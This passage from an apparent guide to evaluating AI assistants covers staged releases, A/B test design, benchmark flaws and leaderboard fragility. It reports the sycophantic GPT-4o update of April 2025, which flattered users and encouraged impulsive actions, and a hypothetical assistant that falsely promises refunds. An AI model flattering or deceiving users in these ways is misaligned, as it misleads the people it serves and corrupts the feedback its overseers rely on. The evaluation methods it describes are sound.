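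If all goes well, the share can rise to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, with a long enough pause at each step for problems to surface. A customer may take two weeks to complain about a refund that never arrived, so a release that goes from 5% to 100% in two days will be complete before anyone could have noticed the problem. The old version must stay ready to take over at once. Switching back protects only later customers, since the shop can't recall an email or easily reclaim a refund.

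### Designing the A/B test

A limited release shows whether the new version fails badly. To find out whether it's better, the shop needs an A/B test.

A trial on real users should randomly assign each customer, rather than each reply or conversation, to a version. If a customer met the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, nobody could tell which one caused her complaint on Wednesday. A simple method is to hash each customer's account number and use the result to assign a version, so she gets the same one every time. Both versions should run during the same weeks, and the comparison should include everyone assigned to a version, even those who left after one message. Dropping them would favour a version that drives unhappy customers away early.

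The groups can still affect each other. If the new version passes more people to staff, everyone waits longer in the queue, including the old version's customers, so the test understates the harm.

The shop should choose one main outcome before the test starts. A good candidate is the share of customers who contact support again about the same problem within seven days. The shop's records already contain it, and it doesn't depend on who clicks a rating button. But the share can also fall because customers give up, so somebody should grade a random sample of conversations from each group without knowing which version produced them. The shop also needs limits on other outcomes, such as refunds that break the policy, unkept promises, transfers to staff and cost per conversation.

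Suppose 20% of customers now contact support again within a week, and the shop wants to detect a fall to 18%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000 customers per version

If nearly every conversation comes from a different customer, an even split gives each version 5,000 customers a week, so the shop would have enough in just over a week. It should still enroll customers for two full weeks, because weekend customers may differ from weekday ones, and then wait seven more days for any repeat contacts from the last customers. If only 10% of customers got the new version, enrolling enough customers would take more than three weeks.

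Stopping the test as soon as a daily check shows a significant result would make a false positive more likely. If two versions are equally good and someone checks after each of ten equal batches, at least one check will show a significant difference at the 5% level about 19% of the time. The staff should still check for harm every day and stop early if, for example, the new version exceeds a limit on unkept promises.

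### Why approval can rise while quality falls

Suppose the new version more often tells customers that their refund is on its way, whether or not it has issued one. The results might look like this:

| Outcome | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share in the first week | 70% | 75% |
| Second contact within a day | 8% | 7% |
| Second contact within three weeks | 24% | 28% |

After one week, the new version looks better on every available measure because customers haven't yet found out that some of the promises are false. Unlike nonresponse bias, this problem would remain even if every customer left a rating.

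A pleasant habit can also become harmful through repetition. One compliment may make a conversation more agreeable, but an assistant that praises every plan for months may lead someone into a bad decision. A two-week test mostly measures the immediate effect, so the shop could keep 5% of customers on the old version for two or three months after the release to look for slower effects.

Approval is even weaker evidence when developers have trained the new version to increase it, as OpenAI did in 2025, because a rise then mainly shows that the training worked.

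### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, mostly to improve its personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately and then combined them.

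The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score the model's replies during training, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping *sycophancy*, or excessive flattery and agreement, in check.

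Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a second model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the predicted score was too easy to raise. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits OpenAI's account.

OpenAI tested candidate versions offline on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and ran separate safety tests. Experienced staff also talked to them in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried them in an A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. Almost all the results looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that a version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test.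 Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day.

The vibe checks went less well. OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, cite three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of the company's published principles for the model and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed the testers' doubts.

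The release and its withdrawal took less than a week:

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday 25 | All users have the update |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 | It starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

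The release took about a day, which left little time to learn from each step. A slower release would have reduced the harm, though even 5% of ChatGPT's users would have been 25 million people a week. A slower release might not have changed the decision, because users in the A/B test liked the model. The replacement was also imperfect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had included in his complaint about sycophantic updates. A team that wants to be able to roll back needs a previous version it has good reason to trust.

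### What OpenAI changed, and what has happened since

In its two accounts of the episode, the other being OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each release;
- let problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
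- try some versions first on volunteers who want to give feedback;
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and count long-term satisfaction more heavily;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

There is good evidence that sycophancy fell soon afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on a fixed set of messages, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in random samples of replies was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the result on the fixed set would be weak evidence by itself. The A/B results are more convincing because they come from real conversations, though a model trained against a scorer may develop faults that the scorer doesn't detect.

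Two months later, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental-health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, which resembles the promised trial with volunteers.

Later figures are less reassuring for two categories in the replay study that are close to the problems of 2025. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the live rate of replies that encouraged harmful dependence on the chatbot rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, and the rate of replies that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2. Replay had predicted a slight fall in both. The rates are still low, and the second increase is based on few cases. But the company didn't foresee that the first rate would more than double, even though it was by then testing specifically for emotional reliance.

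The commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, many of the 0.1% of users who still chose it daily protested, Fortune (2026) reported. Some people want an agreeable model even after public criticism of it, so approval can't settle how agreeable a model should be. These figures don't show whether a tester's unease would now be enough to stop a launch.

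### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

OpenAI's A/B test measured the wrong thing, but the three bugs that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025 got past Anthropic's checks for a different reason. The model was unchanged, but some of the systems running it were faulty. One bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies or caused obvious errors in code. The third, in software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes discarded the most probable next token.

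Anthropic's process included benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and releases to small "canary" groups, but none of these revealed the problem. The company says that its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged reply could still lead to a correct final answer. When the first bug affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, even if it had ruined half of those replies, the pass rate on a test would have fallen by 0.4 points, too little to detect with most test sets. Yet about 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during the incident.

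Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. It then developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the live system, because a test on a healthy server can't detect a fault on another.

Tests and use by staff also failed at first to reproduce the problems behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that each of the three changes responsible got through in its own way:

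| Change | In effect | Why the company released it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to speed up replies | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, which seemed a fair price for speed |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's pause | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, but only in sessions that had been idle |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | The tests that the team ran showed no loss |

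Anthropic measured the first change roughly correctly but misjudged what users wanted. Catching the problem with the second would have required a test in which a user leaves for an hour and returns, and catching the third would have required a broader set of tests, one of which later showed a 3% drop. Many employees had also been using a different build of the product from the public one. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public build, to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and to more gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

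The shop therefore has to keep running its daily tests and reading random conversations after the full release. Users' next messages can help too. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can search these messages for failures that nobody had thought to test for.

### Deciding when the measures disagree

Before the April release, OpenAI's offline results and A/B test looked good, but some testers were uneasy. The two good results shouldn't outweigh the testers' unease just because there were more of them, since some measures would have looked good whether or not the fault existed.

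A better method is to ask how much more likely each result would be if the version had the suspected fault than if it didn't. Multiplying these ratios gives the new odds:

odds of a fault after the evidence = odds before × ratio for each independent result

Suppose the shop's new version might be over-eager, meaning that it agrees with customers and makes promises too readily. The staff put the chance at 10% before testing, or odds of 1 to 9. They then estimate:

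| Result | Chance if over-eager | Chance if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The golden set looks good, but no case covers eagerness | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| The thumbs-up share rises | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| An experienced agent says that it feels wrong | 50% | 10% | 5 |

The odds become 1/9 × 1 × 2 × 5, or about 1.1 to 1, which is a 53% chance. Two of the three results seemed to favour a release, yet the suspected fault is now about five times as likely as before. The numbers in the last two rows are guesses, and another team might choose a ratio of 2 for the agent's opinion and get 31%. The ratio of 1 is much less open to dispute, because a test that covers nothing relevant to the fault gives no evidence about it. Multiplying the ratios also works only if the results are independent of each other. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and as a measure in the A/B test, so the test couldn't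 independently check what the model had learned from the ratings.

A rise in approval may also reflect a real improvement. Lambert asks whether the withdrawn GPT-4o might have been a better assistant for most purposes and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. If so, the model may have been better for the average user, as the A/B test indicated, and the argument against releasing it is how badly it served other users.

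How likely a fault has to be before it justifies a delay depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose waiting a week means that 300 customers miss out on a better answer, while releasing an over-eager version would harm 2,000 before the shop withdrew it. If the two kinds of harm are equally serious, the shop should wait when:

chance of fault × 2,000 > (1 − chance of fault) × 300

This is true whenever the chance exceeds 13%. The threshold is lower if each harmed customer loses money and the others would only have received a clumsier answer.

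Waiting is most useful if the staff spend the time testing the suspicion. The shop can replay 100 messages and show the agent both versions' replies, in random order and without labels, which takes about three hours at two minutes a pair. If she calls only the new reply over-eager in 24 pairs and only the old one in 6, the McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.001. The shop then has measured evidence of the problem and can build new test cases from the 24 replies. If she can't tell the versions apart, she may have been reacting to something unfamiliar, and the shop can go ahead with a limited release. OpenAI described having to choose whether to withhold an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions. It could also have postponed the decision for a few days and built a rough test for flattery.

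Other disagreements call for different checks:

| What the shop sees | Possible explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Higher golden-set score, no change in repeat contacts | The cases don't represent current requests, or the gain is too small to detect | Replay recent conversations and look at the margins of error |
| More thumbs-up, more repeat contacts | Customers like answers that turn out to be wrong | Compare promises with the order records |
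| Better average, worse results for one group | The new version handles some requests badly | Read that group's conversations, and keep the old version for it |
| Good tests, more complaints after release | A server fault, or a situation that no test covers | Go back to the old version, then investigate |

In the last case, the shop shouldn't wait for its tests to confirm the complaints. If about 40 tickets a week normally concern the assistant, 60 in one week would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Returning to the old version for a few days has little downside and can help identify the cause. If the complaints stop, the new version was probably responsible. If they continue, the staff can look for a change that affected both versions, such as a provider's update or an edited help page.

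## What benchmarks and test scores say about product quality

When a provider retires the assistant's model, the shop has to choose another, and its staff see benchmark scores first. Researchers build benchmarks to rank models, so they give every model the same tasks under the same conditions. But the shop needs to predict how many of its own customers' conversations the assistant would handle correctly with a given model.

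A benchmark can rank models correctly but badly mispredict how well they will perform in a product. If two models score 90% and 85% on a benchmark but would handle 74% and 71% of the shop's refund requests correctly, the benchmark ranks them in the right order but overstates both by more than 10 points. According to earlier research cited by van der Maden and colleagues, some practitioners even call standard benchmarks "useless" for their purposes.

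### Different tasks

SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known test of AI programming, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The research group Epoch AI points out that it mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in well-known code. A company with private code in another language can't assume it will get similar results.

Requests also differ in how much detail they include. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions list what the program must support, what it can leave out and how fast it has to be. Users rarely give that much detail. FrontierCode's tasks leave more for the agent to infer, such as the need to fix the same bug elsewhere in the code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading criteria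 test whether a maintainer would accept the code into the project, and a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero.

The new version, released in October 2026, requires larger changes than version 1.1 and has stricter criteria. Scores fell by very different amounts:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
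| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 was 3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the old tasks and 19 points behind on the new ones. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it benefits if people believe that other benchmarks miss what matters. But SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, and its score fell by more than half. Both versions test programming with much the same method. Refund conversations differ from either version much more than the versions differ from each other.

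### Right once and right every time

A benchmark's headline score is usually an average over single attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how often models are right every time. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four closely related versions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From those answers, the researchers estimated each model's chance of answering all four versions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

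The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 attempts had to be right. These three models show how the gap grows:

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on all 16. Much of the wider gap is arithmetic, since small error rates compound when a model has to succeed 16 times. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 97.8% chance of success on every attempt at every question, it would succeed on all 16 about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better than that because, like Devstral-2 on programming tasks, it fails a few questions nearly every time and almost never fails the rest.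 Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from those it sometimes got wrong. Failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others, so the shop can't assume that an assistant that handles the leaking kettle will also handle a sparking toaster.

The 86% doesn't estimate everyday reliability, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed in mid-2026. People got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' scores on one attempt. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. On families without images, the nine best models got all 16 attempts right 83% to 97% of the time, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images. Misreading images matters more to a shop whose customers send photos of damaged goods than to one that handles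 only text.

### Answers seen in training and faulty tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove flawed tasks from an older benchmark. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

One problem was that the models had seen some of the answers. The tasks come from public code that many companies use for training. To see what models could recall, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning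 referred to the software release that had introduced it. The audit shows that the models had seen some tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

The other reason was that many tests rejected correct solutions. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's older model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called "get_annotation", although the task never mentioned that name. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model couldn't pass any of them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure improvement.

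OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. Even with the lower count, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, so faulty tests can raise a score as well as lower it.

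A test can also be correct in what it checks and still accept poor work. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes. METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68 to allow for this strictness, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

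After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Merge rates averaged 24 points below the test scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. Some rejected changes were badly written, while others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had no chance to revise their work after comments, as human programmers normally do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The shop's refund tests would miss similar problems if they checked only the order record, because an assistant could issue every refund correctly and still insult the customers.

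### The product around the model

Kelly and colleagues ran their questions without a system prompt or tools, and their main results use the highest reasoning effort they tested for each model. This setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and a shop might set it low to save time and money. On the measure that requires 16 correct attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra leads the older GPT-6 Astra 92% to 83% at the highest effort. At low effort, the newer model loses 18 to 20 points and the older one only 2.5, which puts the older model ahead by about 81% to 73%. A team that picks the higher-scoring model from the published table and then lowers the effort may therefore get the worse model.

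The rest of the product can matter even more, as with the harness that nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. No public benchmark includes the shop's search, so only the shop can find faults like the one in the kettle case.

### Leaderboards built on votes

Some leaderboards rank models by users' votes instead of test results, which makes them a form of user feedback on a very large scale. Chatbot Arena converts its visitors' choices between pairs of replies into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each model gets a score θ, chosen so that these probabilities fit the votes as well as possible:

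chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Two models with equal scores would each win half the votes. If one model's score is 0.04 higher, it should win about 51% of them.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. In one collection of more than 57,000 votes, removing two was enough to change the leader, according to MIT News. On MT-Bench, which used expert annotators and carefully written prompts, changing the leader took the removal of 83 of 2,575 votes, or about 3%.

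The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes. Losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. What the study shows is that the top two models were practically tied. Sports rankings have the same weakness: The Decoder reports that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in the history of the NBA. By the usual formula, distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even split takes about 19,600 votes between the two models alone:

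n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 19,600

A difference that small would hardly matter to the shop, which can treat the top few models as equal and choose among them on price, speed and its own tests.

LMArena, the site's operator, says it has always published confidence intervals and shown the ties they imply. The site, since renamed Arena, now also publishes a "rank spread", which it defines as the best and worst rank a model could have given those intervals. This deals with near-ties if people look at the spread and not just the rank, though it wasn't a response to Huang and colleagues. LMArena did respond to a different critique in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that only a substantially better model can gain more than a trivial amount, and that submitting the same model twice produces scores within a reasonable confidence interval.

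The voters may not want what a product's users want, and neither the intervals nor the response settles whether they do. As with thumbs ratings, people may vote for a confident wrong answer, and many visitors are only testing models. Voters also see only text, so they can't check whether a promised refund went through. The Decoder reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy became "a bit suspicious" of the leaderboard when a Gemini model ranked far above the second-best but did worse in his own use. That is one person's experience, but more votes of the same kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

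### Whether personal prompts change the ranking

People who distrust benchmarks and leaderboards often test models on their own work. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 92% of the 51 respondents said they judged replies by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by how well the reply suited their way of working. They most often named style and fit with their way of working as the things benchmarks missed.

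The researchers had LLM judges compare answers to original and personalised programming tasks, using four pairs of models and four imagined users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. In five of the 16 combinations of model pair and user, the judges preferred one model on the original tasks and the other on the personalised ones, and both preferences were statistically significant. Neutral rewording never produced such a reversal, so a change of wording alone doesn't explain it.

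All five changes favoured the newer or larger model. On the original tasks, GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote long explanations like a tutor's. The judges preferred the explanations when they took a beginner's point of view. When the request described what a beginner needed, GPT-5.1 adapted and won more often. A product's system prompt can supply the same kind of information, so the shop should compare models using its own prompt.

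The evidence for the reversals is fairly weak. People checked 24 of the judges' comparisons on original tasks and mostly agreed with them, but they checked only eight on personalised tasks, and those results were inconclusive. The judges may have preferred longer or more tailored answers than real users would.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are better at ranking models than at forecasting results, and a ranking is enough to draw up a short list. In Kelly and colleagues' results, ranking the 18 models by one attempt or by all 16 gives almost the same order, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. METR also says its findings aren't a reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

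The shop could start with public benchmarks that resemble its work, such as τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and rule out the models in its price range that score clearly lower. This saves it from testing dozens of models itself. It can then run the 200 test cases in its golden set on the three best candidates inside its own product and choose a model based on the results. At €0.04 a conversation, this costs about €24.

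Anthropic says that teams with their own tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Anthropic sells models and benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but Tursio's faster migrations are consistent with the claim.

Public scores also give teams a common reference point. If a new model does well on every public test of tool use but badly on the shop's golden set, the shop should check its own setup for faults before rejecting the model. The prompt may contain instructions that suited only the old model, or the new model may need a different format for tool calls.

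Product teams also borrow methods from benchmarks. τ-bench, for example, checks the final state of a database and counts how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at the same task. SWE-bench uses one group of tests that should pass only after the bug is fixed and another that should pass both before and after. The shop's capability and regression suites are divided in a similar way. The shop could also copy Kelly and colleagues' families by writing four versions of each critical case.

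### Checking the golden set against live results

A golden set can have the same faults as a public benchmark, so the shop should check whether higher scores lead to better results for customers. For every release, it can record the traffic-weighted score along with what happened afterwards. Suppose it makes a release every two months and collects these figures over a year:

| Release | Golden-set score | Conversations resolved | Repeat contact within 7 days | New order within 60 days |
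|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 72% | 23% | 31% |
| 2 | 83% | 71% | 24% | 30% |
| 3 | 84% | 75% | 21% | 33% |
| 4 | 86% | 74% | 22% | 38% |
| 5 | 88% | 78% | 19% | 36% |
| 6 | 89% | 77% | 20% | Not yet known |

A support agent reads a random sample of conversations and judges whether each one ended with the problem resolved. Repeat contacts come from the shop's records. New orders measure retention, but they arrive late and depend on many things besides the assistant. The 38% after the fourth release may have more to do with Christmas than with the assistant. Even in Google's study, developers' sentiment only weakly predicted whether they would use the same assistant again.

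The scores and the repeat contacts seem closely related, with a correlation of −0.82. But six releases are too few to measure a correlation well. The standard method converts the correlation r to a different scale, adds a margin that depends on the number of releases n, and converts the result back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For six releases, this gives a 95% interval from −0.98 to −0.03, so the true correlation could be nearly perfect or close to zero. With five releases, even a correlation of 0.87 or −0.87 wouldn't be statistically significant. Thirty releases with the same correlation would narrow the interval to between −0.91 and −0.65, but they would take five years at this pace, and the shop would have replaced most of its test cases by then.

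The formula also assumes that the releases are independent observations, which they aren't. Both measures improved during the year, and any two things that improve over the same year will be correlated. Faster deliveries could have reduced repeat contacts without any help from the assistant. From one release to the next, larger gains on the golden set didn't go with larger gains for customers. Repeat contacts fell by an average of 0.3 points the three times the score rose by 2 points, and by an average of 1 point the two times it rose by 1 point. This isn't good evidence against the golden set either, because the difference between two versions on 200 cases has a margin of error of about 5 points, and all of these score increases were smaller than that.

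The link between test scores and product quality is harder to see because the shop releases only versions that pass its tests. It can't learn whether the versions with poor scores would have produced poor results for customers.

METR's study shows the same problem with real data. Its finding that maintainers' merge rates are lower than test scores is well established because it is based on hundreds of reviewed changes. But the study had only five models for comparing how fast the two measures were improving. Merge rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out models that hadn't been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and the standard error grew to 12.1. METR treats the slower rise in merge rates as only suggestive.

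An A/B test for each release gives better evidence because both versions serve customers during the same weeks, so Christmas and late parcels no longer distort the results. The shop can then compare the gain on the golden set with the gain in the A/B test, although six releases will still give it only six pairs of numbers.

It can learn more quickly by comparing individual conversations. Say the staff run the shop's usual graders on 400 random live conversations and then wait a week:

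| Graders' verdict | Conversations | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 340 | 58 (17%) |
| Fail | 60 | 24 (40%) |

The difference is 23 points, with a margin of about 13, so the graders are detecting something related to customers' later behaviour. However, difficult requests may fail more often and also lead to more repeat contacts, whatever the assistant says. The staff should therefore also make the comparison separately for refunds, complaints and order-status questions. If the difference disappears within each type, the graders may only be picking out the hard conversations.

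This checks the graders but not the choice of test cases. To check the cases, the shop can have the same graders score live conversations and compare pass rates with the golden set for each type of conversation. If refunds pass 85% of the time on the golden set but 70% in live use, the refund cases are probably too easy or out of date.

Published research covers parts of the link between test scores and product quality. OpenAI's replay study compared forecasts with live rates of misbehaviour, and METR compared test results with expert judgement. Neither measured whether users got what they came for or returned later, so a team can't use them to calculate how much a change in test scores would change customer outcomes.
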